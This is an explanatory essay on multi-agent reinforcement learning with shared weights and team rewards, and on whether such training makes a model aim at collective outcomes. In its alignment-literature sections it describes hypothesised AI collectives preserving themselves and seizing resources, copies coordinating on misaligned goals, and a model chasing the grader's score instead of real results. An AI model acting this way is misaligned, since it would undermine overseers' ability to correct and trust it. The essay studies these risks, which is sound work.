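# Training copies of one model on a shared team reward: does the model become an optimizer of collective outcomes?

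## Copies of one model, one reward, and what the update computes

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the program to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several of these programs, called agents, into one environment, where each agent's reward may depend on what the others do. Researchers developed much of it on simulated football, StarCraft battles and card games, and some laboratories now train teams of language models in the same way.

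A neural network is a function with a large set of adjustable numbers, called its weights. Several agents in a team can run on the same weights at the same time, each with its own view of the situation, and each running instance is a copy. The weights encode a policy, the rule that gives the probability of every possible action in a given context. Suppose a team of copies receives one score for its joint result, and training uses that score to adjust the weights they share. Does this make the model an optimizer of collective outcomes, meaning one that works for the team in any situation? To answer that, we need to know both which direction training moves the weights and what the finished model does and why. A few lines of algebra settle the first, but the second is much harder to find out.

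### One policy, several points of view

The usual formal model for such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a state that no agent sees in full. At each step, agent i receives its own observation oᵢ and picks an action aᵢ. All the actions together move the environment to a new state, and the team receives a reward. In notation close to that of *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021), the policy is π(aᵢ | oᵢ; θ), the probability of action aᵢ given observation oᵢ under the weights θ. The weights have no agent index because all the agents share them.

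Copies of a model with identical weights can still behave differently because their inputs differ. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of small language models in which every agent is a copy of one model and no agent has a role. In one task, each of four agents receives a private whole number, and the team succeeds if any agent submits the complete list of numbers in ascending order. The agents run the same function throughout, but they write different things because they hold different numbers and read different messages.

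*Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) proves that if every observation carries a label identifying the agent, a single policy can represent any collection of separate policies. The combined policy uses the label to select the corresponding agent's policy. The paper presents this as a result about convergence to optimal policies, which seems too strong, because the proof shows what one policy can express but doesn't guarantee that training will find the combined policy.

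In a language-model team, the prompt can label each copy. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a small company. One copy acts as chief executive, decides how many specialists to hire (up to eight) and writes a role description for each. A "data engineer" and a "quantitative analyst" run on the same weights and differ only in the text they are given.

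Sharing a policy does limit the team when the copies have no label and nothing else differs in what they see. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two identical self-driving taxis. One group of passengers needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis take different groups and 1 if both drive to the same place. Taxis with separate policies can each settle on a different destination and earn 2 every time. Taxis that share a policy and see the same thing can do no better than each tossing a coin, which earns 1.5 on average.

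### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

We can follow the whole training update in a smaller game. Two agents each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

These payoffs form a social dilemma as defined in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025). The group's total payoff rises whenever an agent switches to cooperation (it is 2 with no cooperators, 5 with one and 6 with two). But each agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if it defects). Both agents also prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

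The return of an agent is the total reward it collects over an episode. The game has a single step, so the return is just the payoff. Let the first agent cooperate with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂. Weighting the four outcomes by their probabilities gives the first agent's expected return:

J₁ = 3p₁p₂ + 5(1 − p₁)p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 1 − p₁ + 4p₂ − p₁p₂

The expression for J₂ is the same with the two probabilities exchanged. With both at 0.5, each agent expects 2.25 and the team 4.5.

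### From a score to an update

A training algorithm does not have this formula. It has a policy that it can run and scores that come back. The policy-gradient method, whose simplest form goes by the name REINFORCE, gets from one to the other in three steps. It lets the agents play. For each action they took, it computes the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that action more likely, which is the derivative of the logarithm of the action's probability. Then it multiplies this direction by the return and averages over many episodes:

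∂J/∂θ = average of R × ∂ log π(a | o; θ)/∂θ

*Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, by Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, derives the update for teams. The expected return is the sum, over every possible history, of the history's probability times its reward. That probability is a product of the agents' action probabilities and the environment's probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's part drops out of the gradient because it does not depend on the weights. The gradient is then an average that a program can estimate by playing.

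In the prisoner's dilemma the policy is a single number p, the probability of cooperating. The derivative of log p is 1/p, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −1/(1 − p). At p = 0.5 these equal 2 and −2, so each cooperative move adds twice the return to the update on p, and each defection subtracts twice the return. A real network computes p from its weights, typically using a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) gives the update for that case. The softmax changes the size of the steps but not their sign, so we can work with p directly.

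All the payoffs in the game are zero or positive, so the update makes nearly every action more likely, including the bad ones. It is correct on average because it pushes harder on the better actions, but it is very noisy in practice. Subtracting a baseline from the return reduces this noise. The difference is called the advantage, and it measures how much better the attempt scored than some reference value. Actions from better-than-usual attempts then become more likely, and actions from worse-than-usual attempts become less likely. A baseline fixed in advance doesn't change the average update, because the log-derivatives average to zero. At p = 0.5, for example, they are +2 half of the time and −2 the other half.

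### A baseline made of the team's own attempts

What should the baseline be? Yu and colleagues train a second network to predict the return. Many language-model systems use a cheaper method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which lets the model try the same problem several times and takes the average score of those attempts as the reference. Jha and colleagues apply it with the whole team as the unit. For each problem they run eight independent teams, and team k, with reward Rₖ, gets the advantage

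Aₖ = (Rₖ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token that any member of the team wrote receives this one number. Messages from teammates and results from tools serve as context, and training does not adjust the policy to reproduce them. Zarov and colleagues proceed in much the same way with groups of sixteen attempts, and they discard a group if all its attempts scored the same, since such a group offers no comparison.

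Suppose a two-agent team plays the prisoner's dilemma four times, reaching each possible outcome once, and the team reward is the sum of the two payoffs. The reward is 6 when both cooperate, 5 in each of the two mixed attempts, and 2 when both defect. The mean is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are +1, +0.33 and −1.67 respectively. In a mixed attempt, the cooperator and the defector both receive +0.33. The cooperator's contribution to the update raises the shared p and the defector's lowers it by the same amount, so they cancel. All the learning therefore comes from the attempts in which both copies did the same thing. The procedure never determines which agent earned the 5 points. It still reinforces cooperation here because it compares whole teams, and teams with more cooperation score higher.

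Dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of a step depend on how much the scores for a problem vary. This hardly affects the direction of the step for a single problem, but across a batch it gives some problems more weight than their raw scores would. The update therefore departs from the plain gradient, so describing such training as maximizing the average return is not quite accurate.

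### Four arrangements

Sharing weights and sharing a reward are separate decisions, although people discussing cooperating copies often conflate them. The agents in a team can share one set of weights or each have their own, and each agent can receive a score for its own result or the whole team's score. That makes four arrangements, and language-model systems also use many intermediate ones.

Zarov et al. and Jha et al. both combined shared weights with a team reward. Jha et al. also trained a control group of agents that shared weights but were each rewarded only for their own success. In *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), a leader, several searchers and an answerer run on one language model, with a separate training signal for each role. Because they share weights, an update on the leader's behaviour also changes the searchers.

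Agents with separate weights can each have a full model or an adapter, which is a small set of additional weights on top of an unchanged base model. According to *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026), MAPoRL has one adapter per agent, WideSeek-R1 uses one model for all agents, and M-GRPO uses one model for the leader and another for its subordinates. The training system of *Stronger-MAS* (2025) sends each agent's experience to the policy that agent runs on, and only that policy learns from it.

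*Stronger-MAS* also mixes rewards by adding a role-specific reward to the team reward. When one agent writes code and another writes tests, the team reward is the fraction of a trusted set of tests that the finished program passes.

### The cross terms

The arrangements are easier to compare if each agent's weights have their own index, θᵢ, even when all the weights are equal. The expected return of agent i, Jᵢ, is a function of θ₁, θ₂ and so on, because it also depends on the other agents' behaviour. When the agents share weights, every θᵢ has the same value θ, and training applies to θ every update it would make to any θᵢ.

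With individual rewards, the return of agent i multiplies the log-derivatives of agent i's own actions. Its average is ∂Jᵢ/∂θᵢ, the effect of agent i's behaviour on agent i's return while everyone else stays as they are. On shared weights these pieces all land in the same place, and the update is

Σᵢ ∂Jᵢ/∂θᵢ

Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) proved this identity in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, with an average over the agents instead of a sum. In their interpretation, training picks one agent at random and takes a step that improves that agent's own reward, assuming the rest of the team keeps the current policy. Every agent then gets the new policy, including those treated as fixed when the step was computed.

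A team reward changes one ingredient. The log-derivatives are the same, and the sum of everybody's returns takes the place of agent i's own. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) sets out the two estimators in symbols, and only the multiplier differs. The update on shared weights becomes

Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂Jⱼ/∂θᵢ = d/dθ (J₁ + J₂ + …)

By the chain rule, this is the full gradient of the team's summed return with respect to the shared weights. Compared with individual rewards, the team reward adds the cross terms ∂Jⱼ/∂θᵢ, where i and j are different agents. These terms are the effect of each agent's actions on the other agents' returns.

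The team reward introduces the cross terms in the same way when the agents have separate weights. Peshkin and colleagues showed that when every agent climbs the gradient of the common reward on its own, without sharing weights or knowing what the others do, the steps are the same as if a central controller had climbed the joint gradient. This is again because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and agent i's weights appear only in agent i's own term.

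In the prisoner's dilemma, as the first agent becomes more cooperative, its own return changes at the rate ∂J₁/∂p₁ = −1 − p₂, which is −1.5 at p₂ = 0.5. The other agent's return changes at the rate ∂J₂/∂p₁ = 4 − p₂, which is +3.5 at the same p₂. With individual rewards, the first agent's update uses only the first derivative, but with a team reward it uses the sum of the two, which is +2.

| | Individual reward | Team reward (sum) |
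|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | −1.5 on each agent's p | +2 on each agent's p |
| Shared weights | −3 on the common p | +4 on the common p |

In this game, changing the reward (moving across a row of the table) changes the sign of the update. Sharing p between the two agents (moving down a column) only doubles the update's size, because their updates are added together. An algorithm that averages over agents, as in the version of Vadori and colleagues, would not produce the doubling.

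Computing from raw samples gives the same figures and may be more convincing than derivatives. At p = 0.5 the four outcomes are equally likely. Each agent contributes its reward multiplied by +2 if it cooperated or −2 if it defected.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Update on shared p, individual rewards | Update on shared p, team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 12 + 12 = 24 |
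| Only the first cooperates | 0 and 5 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Only the second cooperates | 5 and 0 | −10 + 0 = −10 | −10 + 10 = 0 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | −2 − 2 = −4 | −4 − 4 = −8 |
| Average | | −3 | +4 |

Under individual rewards the mixed outcomes dominate. The successful defector's 5 points reinforce defection, and the exploited cooperator's 0 reinforces nothing.

The cross terms oppose an agent's own interest in this example, but they don't always. If agents have no effect on each other's returns, the cross terms are zero and both rewards give the same update. If what helps one agent helps all of them, the cross terms have the same sign as the agent's own term, and the updates differ only in size. In the number-listing task of Jha and colleagues, sending its own number doesn't help an agent complete its own list, so the incentive to send it comes entirely from the cross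 terms.

### Sharing weights does not supply the cross terms

A natural objection to the −3 is that rewarding each copy only for its own payoff should still teach it to cooperate, because the two copies share p. If one becomes more cooperative, the other does too. With a common p, each agent's return is 1 + 3p − p², which rises with p at a rate of 2 when p = 0.5.

The individual-reward update does not compute the full derivative of each copy's payoff with respect to the shared weights. It multiplies each copy's payoff only by the gradient of the log-probability of that copy's own action, ignoring that the other copy's action depends on the same weights. The update is therefore the sum of the updates that two unrelated agents would receive.

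When the agents share weights but receive individual rewards, the update is −2 − 2p. This is negative for every p, so training drives p to zero, and each agent's expected return falls from 2.25 to 1. Training has lowered every quantity that any of the rewards measured. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) explains that when players with separate parameters each follow the gradient of their own loss, there is no reason to expect the combined motion to be the gradient of any single function. With only one parameter p, there is always some function whose gradient matches the update, in this case −2p − p², but it is not any agent's return, and it is hard to see what it would mean to say that the model optimizes it.

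When training shared weights on individual rewards converges, it converges to an equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, and mutual defection is the only one in this game. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks*, use updates of this type deliberately. Their network takes a player as input and returns a strategy for it, so one set of weights represents infinitely many players. Their algorithm improves each player's utility as if the other players' strategies were fixed. They aim for an approximate Nash equilibrium, and the players may be competitors, so engineers sometimes want shared weights without a collective objective.

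Under the team reward, the update on the shared p is 6 − 4p. This is positive for every p between zero and one, so training moves towards full cooperation, and each agent ends with 3. But the game is no longer a dilemma. Once both agents receive the sum, cooperating is better whatever the other does, earning 6 rather than 5 if the other cooperates and 5 rather than 2 if the other defects. Emmons and colleagues left the prisoner's dilemma out of their experiments because it cannot become a game with a common payoff without losing its essential structure. Training copies on a team reward removes the conflict of interest from the score, so it does not teach them to resolve one.

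Emmons and colleagues also proved that when all agents in a team share a policy and a payoff, any local optimum where training can stop is a Nash equilibrium, so changing a single copy cannot raise the team's payoff. To see why, suppose one copy could raise the payoff by switching to another action. If every copy shifts a very small amount of probability to that action, exactly one copy switching is far more likely than two or more switching. The expected payoff therefore rises, which means the shared policy was not at a local optimum. The guarantee does not rule out gains from changing several copies together. In the taxi example, both taxis tossing coins is a local optimum for a shared policy, and neither taxi can improve on it alone, but the two could if they changed together in opposite directions.

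### What counts as the team's score

The sum of the agents' payoffs is only one possible team reward. Jha and colleagues use the best outcome in the team. The team gets a positive score if at least one agent reaches the correct answer, minus a deduction of up to a quarter for the tokens the team used. They rejected a sum because it would make large teams score higher simply for being large. They thought an average would encourage agents to solve the problem separately. In their football experiments, Yu and colleagues give every player the sum of the individual players' rewards. The algebra is the same for all of these rewards, with the expected team score in place of J₁ + J₂ + …, and the update follows that score's full gradient.

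In practice the match is less exact. Both language-model projects limit the influence of tokens whose probability has changed a great deal since the model produced them, and both divide by the standard deviation of the group. The score also has extra terms. Zarov and colleagues add up all the agents' rewards until a time limit expires, deduct points for malformed tool calls, and deduct more if the chief executive hires fewer specialists than its budget allows. The updates push this whole score upward, including the hiring penalty, which doesn't directly measure how well the company did its job. The designers added that penalty to make the model practise working in an organization.

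### Training target and pursued aim

The training target is the quantity that the updates push upward. For copies trained on a team reward, it is the expected team score, including any penalties, subject to the approximations just described. A model's pursued aim is what it acts to bring about once trained, including in situations that were not part of its training. A collective optimizer, as the term is used here, is a model whose pursued aim is the team's outcome, so that its copies choose their actions for the effect on that outcome. Knowing the training target exactly is not enough to determine whether a model is a collective optimizer.

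The prisoner's dilemma shows why. Suppose we replace the number p with a language model that reads the payoffs in its prompt, and train two copies on the summed reward until both always cooperate. At least three different models could produce this behavior. One adds up the payoffs and picks the action that is best for the pair. Another has learned to pick whichever action is labeled "cooperate" and ignores the payoffs. A third maximizes only its own payoff, predicts that its copy will choose the same action, and so cooperates to get 3 instead of 1. All three get a team reward of 6 in every training episode, so the reward gives the update no basis for favoring one over another.

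Outside training, simple changes to the game make the three models behave differently. If the two labels are swapped, the model with the habit starts defecting while the other two still cooperate. If the models are told that their partner is a simple program that always defects, the one that adds up payoffs cooperates, because a total of 5 is better than 2, while the one that looks after itself defects, because 1 is better than 0. Both tests measure behaviour and don't involve the weights or the training reward. Experiments of this kind are needed to find out which of the three an actual model resembles. In an early result, Zarov and colleagues report that cooperation did not improve uniformly in their model and varied with the incentives of the situation.

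The calculation in this game settles the training target. It leaves open which of the three models a training run would produce.

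## The case that the shared model becomes an optimizer of the team's outcome

One of the three models that could end up cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma adds up both payoffs and picks the action that is best for the pair. There is a reasonable case that training on a team reward favours this model, at least when the model is capable and its tasks are varied. The case rests on what the team score measures, on the fact that one set of weights controls every copy, and on a guess about what is easiest for a large network to learn.

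### Helping the team at a copy's own expense

Suppose four copies each receive a problem. Half of all problems are easy and half are hard. A copy always solves an easy problem but never solves a hard one working alone. A copy can drop its own problem to check its teammates' work, which gives each teammate a 40% chance of solving a hard problem. A second checker doesn't raise that chance. The team reward is the number of problems solved.

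If every copy works separately, the team solves two problems on average. If one copy checks instead of working on its own problem, the team loses the 0.5 problems that copy would have solved on average, but each of its three teammates solves 0.7 on average instead of 0.5, so the team's average rises to 2.1. Training on an individual reward would make checking less likely, because a copy that checks always scores zero, whereas training on the team reward makes it more likely, because teams with one checker score 0.1 higher on average than teams with none. Because the copies share weights, all four become more likely to check in similar situations, including the three that didn't check this time.

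It is tempting to call this self-sacrifice, but the checker loses only points in an individual score that nobody computes.

Something like this may have happened in Avalon-M1, the model that Zarov and colleagues trained to work as a small company. The share of attempts in which one copy reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67% during training. A reviewer uses time it could have spent on its own part of the job, and the score has no separate term for reviews. The rise fits the argument, although a model could also pick up reviewing as a habit that tends to raise the score.

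### One rule for every copy

In the example, one copy should check and the other three should not. But an update changes the rule that all four follow, and if that rule were "always check", no copy would solve its problem. When nothing distinguishes the copies, the best they can do without looking at their problems is to each check with a probability of about 4%, which gives an average of 2.01. If the prompt names one copy as the checker, the rule can be "check if you are the checker", which raises the average to 2.1. Adding "and if your own problem is hard" raises it to 2.3, because the checker then solves its own problem when it is easy.

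Under a team reward, training reinforces each of these rules according to what happens when every copy follows it. This isn't true with individual rewards, as the prisoner's dilemma showed. The case for a collective aim therefore needs both the shared weights and the team reward.

Economists have worked on the same design problem since the 1950s under the name of team theory. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner gave it its standard form in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). A team, in their sense, is a group whose members have one payoff in common but different information. If oᵢ is what member i observes and αᵢ is the rule that turns this observation into an action, the designer of the team chooses the rules to maximize

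E[u(state, α₁(o₁), α₂(o₂), …, αₙ(oₙ))]

Only one payoff u appears in the formula, so the members have nothing to bargain over. They face a single decision problem, as one person would, except that each part of the decision can use only part of the information. This limit still lowers the team's average. If all four copies in the example could see every problem, one with a hard problem would check whenever at least two problems were hard, and the team would average 2.425. Perfect communication would therefore add 0.125 of a problem to the 2.3 that the team averages when a checker looks only at its own problem.

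According to Emmons and colleagues, team theorists often design a single strategy for all employees in a given category, which is very close to a shared policy. In team theory, though, the designer has the aim, and an employee can follow the strategy without knowing what it is for. Team theory therefore describes the training target of a shared model well, but it doesn't show whether the trained model pursues that target.

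### What holds at a local optimum

Marschak and Radner pointed out that a team's best set of rules must be a Nash equilibrium, because if one member could raise the payoff by changing its rule, the set would not be the best. This is hard to use in practice because the number of combinations of rules grows exponentially with the number of members, and gradient methods search only near the rules they already have. Emmons and colleagues proved that any local optimum of a shared policy is a Nash equilibrium, and their theorem applies to the points where such a search stops.

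Their theorem covers games with finitely many players and actions in which all players receive the same payoff. A symmetry of the game is a way of swapping players that leaves the payoffs unchanged. Two players are equivalent if a symmetry can put one in the other's place, and a strategy profile is symmetric if equivalent players use the same strategy. A symmetric profile is locally optimal if no symmetric profile with nearly the same action probabilities has a higher expected payoff. The theorem assumes only that no small change made by all the copies together would raise the expected payoff, and it concludes that no change by a single copy, however large, would raise it either.

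The proof relies on small shifts in probability making one copy switch alone far more often than several switch together. If ten copies each switch to a new action with probability 0.001, exactly one switches about 220 times as often as two or more do. In the checking example, when nobody checks, the average score rises at a rate of 0.4 as the common probability of checking increases, because there are four copies and a lone checker adds 0.1. A team in which nobody checks is therefore not at a local optimum, and training would not stop there.

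The theorem can apply even to copies in roles as different as chief executive and data engineer. If every copy is equally likely to land in any role, the game of choosing a complete plan for all roles in advance is symmetric, even when the roles and their surroundings differ. Emmons and colleagues call this the veil of ignorance, after the philosophical idea of choosing a society's rules before knowing one's place in it. They expect the situation to be common when AI systems share learned parameters.

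The theorem supports the collective view, because at such an optimum each copy is already doing the best it can for the team, given what the others do. To an observer, each copy would seem to be choosing for the team. But a simple habit can look the same. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that earn 1 if all of them choose action *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the rest choose *c*, and nothing otherwise. If the robots share a rule and choose at random between *b* and *c*, they get the second outcome at most 39% of the time, so their best rule is always to choose *a*, which they can follow without any notion of a team.

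The theorem also doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose two copies earn 1 if both choose *A*, 100 if both choose *B*, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing *A* is a local optimum and an equilibrium, since a lone switch earns nothing, and training that reaches it will stay there. In randomly generated games with two to five players, Emmons and colleagues found that a single run of local search reached the best known solution up to 93% of the time when the games were small, but as little as 24% in harder cases. Taking the best of ten runs raised the rate to at least 87%, but ten training runs of a 120-billion-parameter model would be very expensive.

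As with the two taxis, the team might also do better if several copies changed together. In the checking example without labels, the 4% rule is an equilibrium worth 2.01, yet the team would get 2.1 if one copy always checked and the others never did. Emmons and colleagues proved that, outside some degenerate games, any symmetric local optimum that involves randomizing can be improved by small joint changes in different directions. This was possible in 36% to 60% of their random games, depending on the size of the game, but in none of the games that rewarded everyone for choosing the same action.

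The theorem's proof also requires that each player can move a little probability onto one action without otherwise changing its behaviour. Changing a neural network's weights usually changes its behaviour in many contexts at once, so training may stop at points the theorem does not cover. The paper also proves an approximate version for profiles close to a local optimum, but notes that it may be impossible to verify how close a trained policy is.

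### Why a general model might represent the outcome

A habit is enough for ten robots with three actions, but Avalon-M1's training was more varied. It covered 30,509 distinct tasks in 147 environments, with teams of up to nine copies, and in about a fifth of the attempts one copy worked alone. The chief executive writes the role descriptions in free text, so there is no fixed list of roles to learn. A model that learned a separate habit for every role would have no habit for a role it had never seen, whereas a model that represents the team's goal and predicts which of its available actions would help can use the same method in every role and when it is alone. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about companies and teams, so it may not have to learn much of this method from scratch.

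*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes a general version of this argument. If a capable model pursues any aim other than a high score, that aim will sometimes lower its score in training, and the updates will then push the model to give more weight to the score. In a team, a copy that always finishes its own part first loses points whenever a teammate's part is the bottleneck. Over enough different tasks, most fixed habits will lower the score in some situation. A disposition to choose actions for their effect on the team's result should do so much less often.

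Kokotajlo also gives the main reply, which is that situations where a different aim would lower the score may never come up in training. Such an aim can then survive. His forecast is a set of hypotheses about future systems, with arguments for and against each, and he says that he and his co-forecasters are extremely uncertain.

Another weakness is that the argument may prove too much. Under Avalon-M1's penalty for hiring too few specialists, a model that cared about the quality of the company's work would hire another specialist only when one was useful, while a model that cared about the score would also hire when one wasn't, and would get more reward in training. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies a model that pursues whatever the grader records, which matches the team's outcome only as well as the grader measures it.

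The claim about simplicity is also hard to assess because it depends on what gradient training easily finds in a particular network, and a network with billions of weights has room for many habits.

### The weights as a gene pool

Zarov and colleagues compare their model's weights to a gene pool, and the comparison works well for how a division of labour spreads. The same policy produces the chief executive's choice of roles and the specialists' actions, so when a team does well with a certain division of labour, the update makes both more common in later teams. In software-building tasks, the proportion of hires with a lead role rose from about 1% to 11% over training.

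Biologists also use genes to explain why organisms help others at a loss to themselves. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives spreads when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. Identical copies have a relatedness of 1, so selection favors helping whenever the benefit exceeds the loss. The team reward in the checking example sets the same condition, and checking meets it because the checker gives up 0.5 and its teammates gain 0.6.

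The cause is different, however. In biology, evolution favors helping a relative because the relative carries the same gene and passes it on. Training favors helping because the copies are rewarded for the team's score, and identical weights alone would not have this effect.

"Gene pool" is also a slightly odd term, and the genome shared by the cells of one body is a closer match. A gene pool contains competing variants, and a variant can spread by exploiting other members of its group. But a model has one set of weights at a time, and the variation is in the actions it samples. Every copy in a team gets the same advantage, so the update can't favour one copy's actions at its teammates' expense.

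The cells serve the body without any plan for its survival, so that match supports the collective view less than it first seems to. Selection for reproduction shaped people too, yet most of them do not try to have as many descendants as possible. Kokotajlo counts human evolution as evidence that training can produce proxies, goals that correlate with reward during training and diverge from it later. Genetics gives us good reason to expect useful behaviour to spread through the copies, but much less reason to expect the copies to aim at the team's outcome.

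### Copies as one agent in the alignment literature

The scenario AI 2027 (Kokotajlo et al., April 2025) gives the fullest published description of copies that train together and act as one agent. In March 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain gives its model Agent-3 research challenges to work on with a thousand other copies, and scores them higher for more impressive joint progress. Its successor, Agent-4, learns much of what it knows in simulated corporations made of its own copies. By September, the staff have begun to say "Agent-4 thinks that" when they mean all the copies together.

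In the notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland defend this way of speaking by arguing that the copies are much more alike than the members of any human organization and have far fewer factions. Their main example is self-preservation. A single copy does not try to avoid being shut down, because shutdowns are routine in the collective's research and resisting them would get in the way. The collective, however, does try to preserve itself and to gain resources and influence. As with human corporations, survival helps it achieve its other goals, and organizations that neglect survival tend to lose out to others.

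The point about single copies repeats the selection argument, since a copy that resists shutdown lowers the team's score. The point about the collective is weaker. Competition can select for firms that survive because it lasts for years and some firms go bankrupt. A training algorithm compares attempts that end at a time limit, and a team earns nothing for existing after that. Training could produce a drive for collective survival only if tasks were long enough for survival to affect the score. Zarov and colleagues warn that, in their own method, long-horizon objectives may strengthen the incentive to survive, and that collectives that perform better as they grow may have reason to seize resources.

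In AI 2027, Agent-4 does not pursue the team's score. The scenario gives it drives such as writing code that works, spotting problems quickly and gaining knowledge, and calls the result a complicated mess. Its copies act as one agent because they share these drives, which only partly overlap with the outcome that training scored. So even if the scenario is right that the copies would act as one agent, it does not describe an optimizer of the team's outcome. AI 2027 presents this account of the model's psychology as best-guess speculation.

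*Different senses in which two AIs can be the same*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, makes a more limited claim. It distinguishes several kinds of sameness that people often conflate, including shared weights, shared context, shared memory and shared reward. A shared reward creates an incentive for all the actions it covers to serve it, so those actions could form parts of a joint strategy. Without a shared reward, that incentive is missing, even if one network produces all the actions. For example, one network might play a red, a blue and a green player, with each colour trained only on its own score. In another of the post's examples, which matches the arrangement at issue here, two instances of a model work on different parts of a mathematics problem in separate contexts, and both get a reward if their combined efforts solve it.

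The post gives other reasons why shared weights matter. Models with a common training history may have similar misaligned goals, which would incline them to coordinate, and similar internal concepts, which could help them settle on signals without prior agreement. The post describes these incentives and opportunities, but does not claim that training a model this way will make it want the joint result.

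### Copies that cannot see each other's context

One objection is that it seems strange to call the copies one agent, because each has only its own context and has no access to what the others have read or are about to do.

Emmons and colleagues mention the game theory result that a game for one player with imperfect memory can be read as a game for several players who share a strategy. The standard example is an absent-minded driver who passes two identical exits on the way home and, at each one, can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He has the same evidence at both exits, so he has to follow the same plan at both, like two copies with a shared policy. He is still one person who wants to get home. Missing information about one's other choices makes an aim harder to achieve, but it does not create separate aims. The rule that earned 2.3 in the checking example likewise required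 each copy to know only its own role and its own problem.

Copies of a language model can often share information across their separate contexts. Avalon-M1's copies post to a message board and share files, and each can read the full record of any teammate's work. But a message reaches a copy only at its next turn, and once a copy's context is nearly full, a summary of at most 12,000 tokens replaces the older part. Kokotajlo imagines much closer contact for Agent-3, in which millions of copies store internal vectors in a common database and read each other's, so they could share complex memories without putting them into words.

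The objection is stronger when it concerns what the model learns in each context. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* describes a model that writes code in some contexts and criticizes code in others, and is trained differently for each. The post suggests that if the model can tell which context it is in, it could be useful to think of the two groups of contexts as two agents, although the weights are identical. A single team score removes one source of this split, because coders and critics then learn from the same reward. Systems with a separate training signal for each role, such as *MultiAgent-OPD*, still have that source.

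## The case that copies learn roles and habits without a collective aim

When copies are trained as a team, the team's score enters the update only as a multiplier, so a good score makes the copies more likely to repeat what they did. That may be its only effect, and the model could learn many behaviours that went with good team scores in training without ever adopting the team's success as a goal.

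### Reward as reinforcement and reward as a goal

In the checking example, one good rule was to check the teammates' work if the prompt names you as the checker. Very different computations could lead a copy to do this. It might recognize the word "checker" and start reading its teammates' work, as it would follow any other instruction. Or it might estimate how many problems the team will solve with and without a check, and check if that would solve more. When the team does well, the update strengthens whatever in the network made the check more likely. If the copy was responding to the label, the update strengthens that response and has no step that replaces it with an estimate of the team's results.

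This also answers the selection argument that training favours whichever aim earns the most reward. Selecting for a high team score selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies one. If every successful team in training wrote accurate bug reports, the updates would favour accurate bug reports as much as success. Training could favour one over the other only in episodes where one occurred without the other.

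"Reward as a goal" is also ambiguous, because a model might want what the team is supposed to produce, such as working software, or it might want the score. A collective optimizer wants the working software and would give up the score to get it.

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about reward and teams before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already have thoughts such as "what will the grader check?" and "what does the team need?", which a good score could reinforce. For this reason, one argument against either goal fails for language models. The argument is that training can only strengthen thoughts a model already has, and a network that starts from random weights has none about reward or teams.

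### Being optimized and being an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. A bottle cap, for example, is designed to keep water in a bottle, but it doesn't optimize for anything. The paper calls a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents. A collective optimizer might not meet this definition, since a model could act for the team's outcome in new situations without an explicit search. The paper leaves open whether a system needs search to have coherent objectives.

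If training does produce an optimizer, two objectives are involved:

θ* = the θ that maximizes E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = the policy π that maximizes E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The base objective, O_base, is what training uses to score the policy, which here is the team reward. The mesa-objective, O_mesa, is what the trained model uses to choose between its options. Training selects the weights θ by how well the resulting policy scores on O_base, so O_mesa affects which weights are selected only through the behaviour it causes.

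Their example of a button and a lamp shows how little this constrains O_mesa. The reward depends on the lamp, which turns on only when the button is pressed, after a ten-second delay. A model whose objective is button presses and a model whose objective is light will both press the button as often as they can. Training can't distinguish them because it compares only what they do, even though an observer could infer that the lamp matters from the reward arriving with the light and not with the press. In a software team, a bug report could play the role of the button, with a working program as the lamp.

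There are also reasons to expect a proxy goal. One is that a proxy takes less work to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child has to work out the effect on its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Caring about pain directly takes much less work. Similarly, a copy that wants to write good bug reports doesn't have to work out how each report will affect the finished product. Another reason is that proxies may come first in training, because caring about the final outcome is useful only once the model can predict how its actions lead there.

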